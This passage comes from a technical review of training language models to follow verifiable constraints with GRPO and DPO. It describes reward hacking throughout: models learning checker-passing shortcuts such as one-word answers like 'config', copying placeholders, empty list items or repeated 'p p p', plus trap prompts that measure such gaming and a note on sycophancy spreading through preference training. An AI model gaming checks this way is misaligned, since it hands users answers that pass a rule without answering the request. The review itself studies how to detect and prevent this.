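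The judge's instructions affect the size of the loss. Both groups gave the judge nearly the same instructions, which were to score each response from 1 to 10 based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and how well it conforms to the constraints. But the judge was meant to rate the response as an answer to the request alone. A judge that isn't shown a 30-word limit will mark down a 30-word answer for lack of depth. Because the trained models write shorter answers, some of the loss could come from the judge scoring detailed answers higher, even on prompts the model passed both times.

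A few constraints make the quality score meaningless, because a model that obeys them will get a very low one. Three of IFBench's 58 constraint types tell the model to copy some text, and two of these explicitly tell it to ignore the request or not to answer it. Pyatkin and colleagues say they checked the test by hand to avoid prompts where a model could fulfil only the request or only the constraint, but these types seem to require that choice.

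Copying prompts can't explain most of the decline, however. If all the types are equally common, and the score on every copying prompt fell from 10 to 1, the average would drop by about half a point, but it dropped by 1.55. They also can't explain the loss where the model passed both times, because a correct copy should get the same score before and after training.

Constraints that tell the model to repeat the request or the instruction without acting on it may matter more in training. IFTrain also includes such constraints, and Yoon and colleagues trained on them, so they could explain some of the models' tendency not to answer. Retraining without them would show how much.

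### How on-policy training finds a shortcut

RLVR is on-policy, meaning the model learns from responses it writes during training. To study how this changes a model's behaviour on a task outside the training data, Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on IFTrain's constraints, then gave them problems from the AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition.

Before training, responses often began with a step-by-step derivation. As training continued, more and more began by stating an answer. The share of problems that the model solved at least once fell, both with four attempts and with 32.

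Most of the change was at the start of the response. "Answer" became the most likely first token in both models, although the first token that training promoted had an average probability of only 1.9% in one starting model and 0.4% in the other. Elsewhere, training mostly reordered tokens that were already likely in the starting model. Even at the positions that changed most, at least 89% of the trained models' top-ranked tokens had been among the starting model's top three.

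Wei's group then forced the trained models to begin their responses the way the starting models would have. Both solved more problems within 32 attempts, on the AIME and on another mathematics test. So the models could still solve these additional problems, but had stopped beginning their responses in the way that led to a solution. The reverse experiment was less clear, because forcing the starting models to answer directly hurt Qwen3-8B-Base but not Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

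In what Wei and colleagues call *verifier-induced support reshaping*, good responses to another task become so rare that the model seldom produces one in a limited number of attempts, and later reinforcement learning has nothing to reward. When they trained the constraint-trained model on mathematics, the share of prompts that received both right and wrong answers fell from 33.6% to 1.6% within 20 steps. The model was solving more problems by then, but GRPO can't learn from a prompt when every response to it gets the same reward.

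Some results don't suggest that the model is gaming the checker. On MathIF, which puts constraints on the answers to mathematics problems, training with GRPO on constraints raised the share of responses that obeyed the rules from 25.0% to 43.1%. The share with a correct answer rose slightly, from 35.9% to 37.7%, and the share that did both rose from 9.4% to 14.8%. On ReasonIF, where the constraints apply to the reasoning, the share with a correct answer fell from 46.7% to 43.8%, but the share that was correct and also obeyed the rules still rose. Each setting had only one training run, so small changes may not repeat.

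These experiments suggest how a model could come to give an answer like "config". An opening with a probability of 1.9% would appear in about one in seven groups of eight responses. If it helps the response pass, GRPO makes it more likely, so it appears and is rewarded more often in later groups. Over tens of thousands of prompts, a rare opening can become the model's usual one.

### What the Olmo 3 models show about DPO

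The Allen Institute for AI released a checkpoint of its Olmo 3 models after each training stage, so DPO and RLVR can be compared within one family. Yoon and colleagues tested three matched pairs on IFBench. In all three, the model satisfied more constraints after RLVR than after DPO, but its responses were lower in quality and less likely given the request alone.

The institute's report, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives scores for four models after each stage. The Think models reason before answering and the Instruct models don't. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled win rates.

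| Model | IFBench, SFT | IFBench, DPO | IFBench, RLVR | AlpacaEval 2, SFT | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Think | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| 32B Think | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |
| 7B Instruct | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| 32B Instruct | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

After RLVR, every model scored higher on IFBench than it had after DPO, and all but the smaller Think model scored lower on AlpacaEval 2. The institute later extended the larger Think model's RLVR from 750 steps to 2,300. Its IFBench score rose from 47.6 to 68.1, while its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 74.2 to 69.1, the same as before DPO.

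The RLVR stage also covered mathematics, code and general chat, which could also have caused the trade-off. But the institute saw the same trade-off in a run on IFEval-style constraints alone, where higher IFEval scores came with lower AlpacaEval scores.

The comparison may reflect the difference in data more than the difference in method, so it does not show that DPO resists gaming. The institute did not use a checker to label its DPO pairs, and a model is unlikely to learn to exploit a checker that played no part in choosing its training data. For the Think models, only about 23,000 of the 200,000 prompts came from sets built around precise constraints, and DPO slightly lowered both models' IFBench scores.

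### Why DPO might game a checker less

Standard DPO doesn't search for new responses, so it can't reward an answer like "config" unless the pairs already contain one. If a strong model writes the training responses, it will probably answer most requests properly, and developers can read or filter the pairs before training. For example, filtering by AutoIF's match score should remove a list of keywords given as the answer to a profit calculation.

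Each preference pair also has less effect on training as the model learns to favour the preferred response under DPO, whereas GRPO keeps reinforcing a shortcut as long as some other responses in the group fail.

DPO may look safer than GRPO partly because it changes constraint satisfaction less. In Pyatkin and colleagues' comparison on the same prompts, DPO ended about ten points behind GRPO on IFEval. GRPO also does little harm when it improves constraint satisfaction only slightly. When Yoon and colleagues increased the penalty for moving away from the reference model until Qwen3-1.7B kept its original quality score of 3.98, its constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22 to 23.00. A fair comparison would match a DPO model with a GRPO model that passes the checkers equally often, such as an earlier checkpoint from the same GRPO run.

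### Why some gaming is still likely

DPO can strengthen a shortcut that is already in the preference pairs. Suppose a model gives a bare one-line answer 2% of the time, and these answers pass the checker 90% of the time, compared with 30% for its other answers. If 10,000 pairs each match a random passing response with a random failing one, about 580 of the chosen responses would be one-liners, but only about 30 of the rejected ones. DPO would then train the model to favour one-line answers without sampling any new responses.

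*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that features unrelated to quality can easily dominate DPO. The researchers built pairs the way the Olmo 3 team did, with a larger model writing every chosen response and a smaller one writing every rejected response. They compared these with pairs of responses that came from many models and were ranked by a judge.

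During training, models learned to tell chosen from rejected responses much more accurately when the pairs came from only two models. The trained models were no better, although higher accuracy normally suggests that training is working. OLMo2-1B gained 7.8 points on IFEval from the judged pairs and lost 0.3 on average from the two-model pairs.

The chosen and rejected responses were easy to tell apart by style. In two sets of answers to school mathematics problems, a simple classifier that used formatting features such as bold type and hash signs, but not length or content, ranked a chosen response above a rejected one 83% of the time in one set and almost always in the other. Using several pairs of models to write the responses, without a judge, helped three of the four models tested, so part of the problem came from using only one pair.

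Training on preferences can also teach a model unintended traits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model agreed with users to please them more than twice as often after DPO, and that this sycophantic agreement stayed high through RLVR. Training only on pairs of responses from a strong and a weak model produced more sycophantic agreement than training only on pairs judged by GPT.

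Neither study used a checker to label its pairs. When one model writes both responses in a pair, differences between writers can't predict the label, but features that help a response pass the check, such as brevity, still can.

Online DPO carries more risk than standard DPO because a shortcut that appears once can enter the next round of preference pairs, much as it can spread under GRPO. Dong and colleagues' AutoIF experiments used online DPO without visible harm to knowledge or mathematics scores. That doesn't rule out harm to general helpfulness, because those scores also barely moved in the GRPO run that cut Tülu's AlpacaEval win rate by a third.

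In the experiments on cross-relational preference learning, training on plain rule-verified pairs lowered FollowBench scores. Either gaming the checker or imitating a stronger writer could explain the drop, and telling which requires reading the responses.

### A test for a DPO model

A developer can run the following test with the checkers, the reference model, a judge and a few hundred constrained prompts that weren't in the training data. Preferably, some of these prompts use constraint types that were also held out of training.

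1. **Audit the pairs before training.** For any feature that a response either has or lacks, the share of labels it predicts is ½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|, where p_c and p_r are its frequencies among chosen and rejected responses. If bold type appears in 70% of chosen responses and 40% of rejected ones, it predicts 65% of the labels. Curci and colleagues' classifier does the same for many features at once. Test each constraint type separately, because opposite patterns can cancel out in the total, and leave out features that the rule itself requires. Have a judge score both sides on the request too, since DPO will learn to answer badly if the chosen responses are worse.

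2. **Collect responses from both models.** Have the reference model and the DPO model answer each prompt with its constraint and again without it. A fall in quality on the bare requests means that the damage has spread beyond prompts with rules. Remove constraints that tell the model not to answer.

3. **Compare quality within each group of verdicts.** Look first at prompts that both models pass. Show the judge the request and the constraint, explain that code has already checked the constraint, and ask only how well each response answers the request within that limit. Repeat the comparison with the responses in the opposite order, and use a second judge from another developer. If score differences have a standard deviation of three points, 200 prompts in this group give a standard error of about 0.2. That is enough to detect a loss as large as the 1.26 points under RLVR, but not one of 0.3.

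4. **Estimate what the constraint costs.** On prompts that only the DPO model passes, keep sampling from the reference model until one of its responses passes, up to perhaps 32 attempts. Compare that response with the DPO model's. Both now obey the same rule, so the rule alone can't explain why one is worse. Prompts that the reference model never passes have to stay out of this comparison.

5. **Look for sudden changes in form.** Compare the length, first few words and likelihood given the request alone, again within each group. A higher likelihood isn't always good news, because repetitive text is also easy to predict. Then read the 50 responses that changed most. An answer such as "config" is obvious to a person, even when the average scores look healthy.

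## Training signals that protect the answer to the request

A checker doesn't measure whether a response answers the request, so researchers have tried adding a second training signal that does. They have used reward models, judges and the likelihood of the response. Most tested these signals with GRPO, where the signals can score whatever the model writes during training. In DPO, developers have to apply the signal earlier, when they choose the preference pairs.

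### Adding a reward model

Pyatkin and colleagues combined the checkers with a general reward model, which scores how good a response is overall. If *V* is the reward from the checkers and *S* is the reward model's score, the reward for GRPO is

- V + 1, if V > 0 and S > 7
- V − 0.5, if V > 0 and S ≤ 7
- V, if V ≤ 0.

The threshold of 7 is roughly the average score this reward model gives. On a prompt with one constraint, a good response that passes the checker earns 2, a poor one that passes earns 0.5, and any response that fails earns 0. On prompts with several constraints, a good response can earn more than a poor one that meets more of them. If each constraint is worth one point, a good response that meets one of two earns 2, while a poor one that meets both earns 1.5.

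The table gives the results for the Tülu 3 8B model that had already been through DPO.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| GRPO, checkers alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| GRPO, checkers and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The reward model prevented most of the loss on open requests, but it removed more than half of the gain on IFEval and three quarters of the gain on IFBench. Responses that obey IFBench's more awkward rules may read badly enough to fall below the threshold. The mixed run also sampled 8 responses per prompt instead of 16, which could explain part of the difference. Pyatkin and colleagues tested this reward only with GRPO.

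### An intent check and trap prompts

A reward model's score averages many qualities, while a strict judge can assess a narrower criterion. *IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets, "like <<title>>". A checker that looks only for the brackets will accept the literal text "<<title>>".

Their method uses Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to identify what the user wanted and check whether the response provides it. A response gets a reward only if it passes this intent check, the code check for every hard constraint and the judge's checklist for every soft one. A good answer therefore can't make up for a broken rule, as it can in Pyatkin and colleagues' reward.

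Guo and colleagues also wrote trap prompts to measure how often a model games the checkers. Each one invites a known shortcut, such as copying a placeholder, writing a list of empty items or repeating "p p p" to reach a minimum length. A program searches the response for that shortcut. The trap prompts aren't used in the reward, so the model can't learn to avoid being caught by them.

When the reward came from code alone, the model's shortcut rate on trap prompts peaked at 66%. Guo and colleagues credit the intent check with lowering the rate from 14.5% to 7.6%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 72.6 on IFEval before training, 83.7 after training with the intent check, and 90.0 after training without it. Some of the extra 6.3 points without the check probably came from shortcuts.

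The average over 12 benchmarks of general ability barely changed, from 67.0 to 67.2. The results on soft constraints were mixed. On FollowBench, the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 72.0 to 81.3 on style and from 77.3 to 83.6 on situation, but fell from 57.6 to 48.8 on content, a loss of about 11 responses out of 125. The model also gained 12.4 points on WildBench, a test built from real user requests, but Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct judged both that test and the training responses, so the gain may partly come from learning what that judge scores highly.

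The intent check takes a lot of compute. Training the smaller model took about 35 hours on eight GPUs, with another eight running the judge, for a total of about 560 GPU-hours. A 7-billion-parameter judge also reduced gaming, but the general average fell by 2.3 points.

Guo and colleagues tried DPO on the same 3,625 prompts. With 64 responses per prompt, the IFEval score fell from 72.6 to 71.5, and eight rounds of iterative DPO left it at 72.6. Only 20% of the prompts produced a usable pair, so the first run had about 730 prompts to learn from. That shortage, rather than a weakness in DPO, could explain the lack of improvement. The 20% figure is oddly low, though. Twice as many prompts had at least one passing response, so all 64 responses would have had to pass on half of those, even though Guo and colleagues had selected difficult prompts. The comparison covers only IFEval, so it doesn't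 show whether DPO takes fewer shortcuts than GRPO.

### Code for hard constraints and a judge for soft ones

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, used code to check length, format and keywords, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, to judge all other constraints. The code and the model each return 1 if the response meets all the constraints assigned to them and 0 otherwise, and GRPO's reward is the average of the two scores.

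The constraints in this reward protect the answer indirectly, although no part of the reward directly checks whether the response answers the request. Peng and colleagues had a model list constraints, such as content or style, that each existing response already met. Each set of constraints therefore describes parts of a real answer, and a one-word reply would fail most of them.

The experiments trained a Tülu 3 model that had been through SFT only, first with the full reward and then with parts of it removed. Multi-IF tests instructions given over several turns, and the table shows results for the third turn.

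| Reward for GRPO | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Code for hard, judge for soft | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| Judge for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| Judge for soft constraints only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Code for hard constraints only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |

Training with a reward based on code alone lowered the CFBench score, while adding the judge raised it by nine points. Code alone also gave the lowest IFEval score of the four, even though IFEval contains only hard constraints. About 78% of the constraints in the training prompts were soft, so the code-based reward did not check most of what the prompts asked for.

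Peng and colleagues conclude that the full method preserves general skills. Their Tülu model rose from 7.9 to 22.0 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 78.8 to 83.4 on GSM8K. A second model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, fell from 16.6 to 15.5 on AlpacaEval 2 but gained three points on GSM8K. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the judge prevented any harm, because Peng and colleagues report no general scores for the run on code alone. The Tülu model's AlpacaEval 2 score also started too low to fall far, whereas Pyatkin and colleagues' model was already good at answering open requests before GRPO made it worse.

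Judging each batch of 512 responses with QwQ-32B took eight GPUs and about 180 seconds, which was 80% of the training time. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on QwQ-32B's judgments took 120 seconds on one GPU, but the model trained with this smaller judge scored 80.0 on IFEval, compared with 84.5 when QwQ-32B was the judge.

Judging takes less compute for DPO, since each response needs to be judged only once. For eight responses to each of 16,000 prompts, QwQ-32B would take about 100 GPU-hours and the smaller judge about eight. Running the checkers first and judging only the responses that pass would reduce this further.

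Peng and colleagues didn't train with DPO, but one of their pilot tests is directly relevant to labelling preference pairs. Each method had to pick which of two responses followed an instruction better. (The test is also called IFBench but is unrelated to Pyatkin and colleagues' benchmark.) Code alone was right on 48.6% of pairs, QwQ alone on 37.4%, and the two together on 58.1%. When the responses differed only in a soft constraint, code alone was right on 13.2%. That is far below the 50% expected from random guessing, so ties must count as errors. Adding a judge such as QwQ would therefore mainly let developers use pairs that the code checkers cannot separate.

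### A likelihood bonus instead of a judge

Yoon and colleagues designed CALIF, a reward for GRPO that needs no judge. Their Bayes decomposition separates whether a response meets the constraint from how likely the response is given the request alone. The checkers measure only the first factor, and CALIF adds a bonus based on the second.

Before training, the starting model writes two responses to each prompt, one with the constraint included and one without it. A frozen copy of the model then calculates how likely each response is, on average per token, given the request alone. The response written with the constraint sets the lower bound, and the other sets the upper bound.

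| Likelihood of a new response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below the lower bound | The share of constraints met |
| Between the bounds | The share of constraints met, plus 0.1 if it meets any |
| Above the upper bound | 0 |

A response below the lower bound fits the request less well than what the model wrote before training, so it keeps the checkers' reward but gets no bonus. A response above the upper bound is more predictable than the model's natural answer, which often means the response repeats itself.

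Even a bonus of 0.1 can strongly affect training, because GRPO usually divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. If all eight responses to a prompt pass the checker and four earn the bonus, the gap between 1.1 and 1.0 has the same effect as a gap between 1 and 0. CALIF can therefore improve answers to prompts whose constraints the model already meets, where the checkers alone provide no signal.

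Averaged over the five settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction on IFBench from 26.98 to 34.64, while response quality went from 4.51 to 4.59. Training with the checkers alone raised satisfaction by more than twice as much, but quality fell by a third. ComplexBench's measure of usefulness averaged 57.7 before training, 57.6 after CALIF and 51.4 after ordinary GRPO.

Yoon and colleagues tested whether both bounds are necessary by removing them one at a time in experiments with Qwen3-1.7B. They also tried a simpler bonus that grows with likelihood and has no bounds.

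| Reward for GRPO | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checkers alone | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |
| No lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| No upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
| Bonus grows with likelihood | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |

Without the lower bound, very short responses also earned the bonus, and responses became as curt as they did with no bonus. Without the upper bound, responses became longer and worse. The unbounded bonus harmed responses the most, because the model learned to repeat itself. Only 18% of the two-token sequences in its responses were unique, compared with 71% before training.

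CALIF takes little compute, since it reuses the frozen reference model and adds at most one calculation per response. Yoon and colleagues compared it with a bonus from a 30-billion-parameter judge, using the Tülu 3 8B model. The judge's bonus led to higher quality (5.43 versus 5.23 for CALIF) but lower constraint satisfaction (26.89 versus 29.78). The judge had an advantage on quality because its instructions were the same as those used in the test.

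This Tülu model also scored about 30 on IFBench when trained with Pyatkin and colleagues' reward model. All three ways of protecting quality thus produced scores between 27 and 30, far below the 44.6 from training with the checkers alone. Part of that higher score must have come from responses that a user wouldn't want, but the extra signals may also have prevented some real progress on constraints.

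### Staying close to the reference model

Developers could instead raise the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In Yoon and colleagues' GRPO runs, the penalty that restored Qwen3-1.7B's response quality was the strongest of the seven they tried, with a coefficient of 0.05. It left constraint satisfaction at 23.00, barely above its starting value, while CALIF reached 28.78 at about the same quality. Guo and colleagues likewise found that a penalty didn't prevent high rates of gaming without the intent check.

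This suggests that raising β in DPO could have a similar drawback, since β comes from the same kind of penalty. The penalty applies to any change in the model's behaviour, so it discourages the changes needed to follow the rule as well as bare one-word answers. A high β might then protect the answers mainly by reducing what the model learns from the pairs.

However, the result can't be applied directly to DPO. The two coefficients aren't on the same scale, so 0.05 in GRPO doesn't correspond to a β of 0.05. DPO also learns from fixed responses, and if the pairs contain few shortcuts, β may have little harm to prevent. The effect of β on this trade-off will remain unknown until someone trains models on the same rule-verified pairs at several values of β and compares response quality between those that satisfy equally many constraints.

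### Preference training before reinforcement learning

Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *STAIF*, use a DPO-style method for soft constraints and then GRPO with checkers for hard ones. In the first stage, each prompt has one chosen response and three rejected ones. A model writes the rejected responses after half of the soft constraints have been dropped, after all of them have been dropped, or after all of them have been reversed. The loss is

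−log [e^(r_c) / (e^(r_c) + e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + e^(r₃))],

where each *r* is β times the log-ratio between the model being trained and the reference model, for the chosen response (*r_c*) or a rejected one. With a single rejected response, this is the ordinary DPO loss.

The second stage rewards the share of hard constraints met. The table shows strict prompt-level scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench |
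|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 24.4 |
| First stage only, one rejected response | 76.3 | 34.0 |
| First stage only, three rejected responses | 79.4 | 38.4 |
| Second stage only | 80.2 | 37.8 |
| Both stages | 87.0 | 44.2 |
| DPO, then GRPO, each on all constraints | 84.5 | 41.1 |

Using both methods clearly helped. Separating the two kinds of constraint helped less, adding 3.1 points on IFBench, or about nine prompts in a single run. The IFBench scores are more reliable than the IFEval scores because Hong and colleagues used IFEval to choose which checkpoint to keep.

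The first stage is the most relevant to DPO. Its rejected responses came from prompts that kept every hard constraint, yet training with them raised the IFBench score by 14 points. The model may have learned to pay more attention to all kinds of constraints. It may also have imitated the stronger models that wrote the data, but SFT on the dataset scored only 29.2, so imitation probably explains only part of the gain.

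Hong and colleagues report that response quality did not suffer. Over the two stages, the MT-Bench score rose from 7.4 to 7.5 for Qwen and from 6.3 to 7.1 for a Tülu 3 model. They don't give MT-Bench scores for the second stage alone, so it isn't clear that the first stage protected quality. Pyatkin and colleagues' Tülu model and the Olmo 3 models had also been through preference training before RLVR, and most of them still got worse at open requests. So earlier preference training is not enough to prevent this decline when the reward in the final stage comes only from the checkers.

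### Choosing pairs by quality as well as by the checker

For DPO, the simplest way to use these ideas is to require the chosen response to pass both the checker and a quality threshold. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to the ice-rink question under a 50-word limit:

| | Good answer | Poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Within 50 words | 6 | 4 |
| Too long | 5 | 1 |

If a program randomly pairs responses that meet the word limit with responses that exceed it, 60% of the chosen responses and 83% of the rejected ones will be good answers. DPO would then favour poor answers as well as short ones. If the chosen responses must also meet a quality threshold, they will all be good, and DPO will favour good answers instead. Applying the threshold to the rejected responses too would make every response good, so DPO would train only for the word limit.

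The threshold can also create pairs in which both responses meet the limit but only one answers the question. In DPO, these pairs train the model to answer well while following the rule, without ever rewarding it for breaking the rule. CALIF's bonus does the same in GRPO when every response passes.

Developers already use quality thresholds for DPO. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes 98,273 pairs in which the chosen response had to score at least 8 and at least two points more than the rejected one. On verifiable prompts, though, rules determined the score, so the threshold didn't necessarily test the answer itself. AutoIF's match score and the checklists that combine a judge with code come closer to doing so, and both produced useful DPO data. A direct test, which has yet to be done, would compare training on the same rule-verified pairs with and without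 a quality threshold, and then measure answers to open requests.

CALIF's likelihood measure could replace the judge. A developer would calculate how likely each response is given the request alone, and drop pairs in which the chosen response is much less likely than the rejected one. This would remove a chosen response like "config" with very little computation, but it might also remove good answers to unusual rules. Nobody has tested it with DPO.

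### Matching length and source

A quality threshold doesn't prevent DPO from learning differences in length or style. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes dropping DPO pairs, at least in the safety data, if one response had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. If a prompt set a 50-word limit, this rule would keep a pair of responses with 45 and 60 words but drop a pair with 45 and 200.

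The shorter response would still win every time, so the developer would also need prompts that set minimum lengths. Very similar responses are also risky, because likelihood displacement was strongest in pairs that the model represented similarly. The report does not compare results with and without the filter, and its pairs came from a judge rather than a checker.

Taking both responses in a pair from the same model has better support. Kim and colleagues got good results doing this with rule-verified pairs, and Hong and colleagues' first stage did well with a stronger model writing both responses. Neither study changed only the source, so they don't show how much matching it contributed. The safety experiments in *More is Less* compared sources but didn't use checkers.

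The most closely matched preference pair possible is a failed response and a corrected version of it. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* tests SPAR, which uses a tree search to repair the model's own failures. With online DPO, SPAR raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 26.5 to 33.7 on IFBench but lowered it from 50.9 to 29.6 on FollowBench. A fall that large may mean the run went wrong in some other way, but the result still shows that closely matched pairs don't guarantee that a model will keep following soft constraints.

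### Mixing in general preference pairs

General preference pairs can offset a shortcut that the model learns from the constraint pairs. In the earlier example, the shorter response won 80 of 100 pairs, and a model that learned only this shortcut would favour short responses by a margin of 1.39. If the developer adds 100 general pairs in which the longer response wins 60 times, the shorter one wins 120 of 200 overall. The margin that best fits the combined pairs falls to log(120/80), or 0.41.

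This calculation assumes that the model applies the same habit to every prompt. It could instead learn to be brief when a prompt contains a rule and thorough when it doesn't. General pairs would then protect the answers to open requests but not the answers to constrained ones. Protecting those would take pairs that compare the quality of answers under the same constraint.

DPO training sets commonly mix rule-verified pairs with general ones. Tülu 3 and TeleChat2 combined constraints with general prompts, as did Li and colleagues for the Index chatbot. None of them compared training on rule-verified pairs alone with training on the same pairs in a mixture, so the right proportion is unknown. A simple experiment could compare, for example, adding no general pairs, an equal number, and three times as many.

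### Choosing a checkpoint

Developers can also protect quality when choosing which checkpoint to keep. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) applies this kind of checkpoint selection to DPO for summaries, where a verifier tests whether the source supports each claim. A model can lower its rate of unsupported claims by including fewer claims, much as a one-word answer satisfies a limit on repeated words.

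The study therefore kept the checkpoint with the fewest unsupported claims among those that met three conditions. At least 80% of a checkpoint's summaries had to pass a quality check, and on average the summaries had to be at least 95% as long as the original model's and contain at most 0.5 fewer claims.

A developer training on rule-verified pairs could choose the checkpoint that satisfies the most constraints among those whose answers to open requests are no worse than before training. The length condition should apply only to prompts without a length rule. Nobody has tested this selection method on constraints, but it needs no new training and would exclude checkpoints that improve on IFEval while their answers to open requests get worse.
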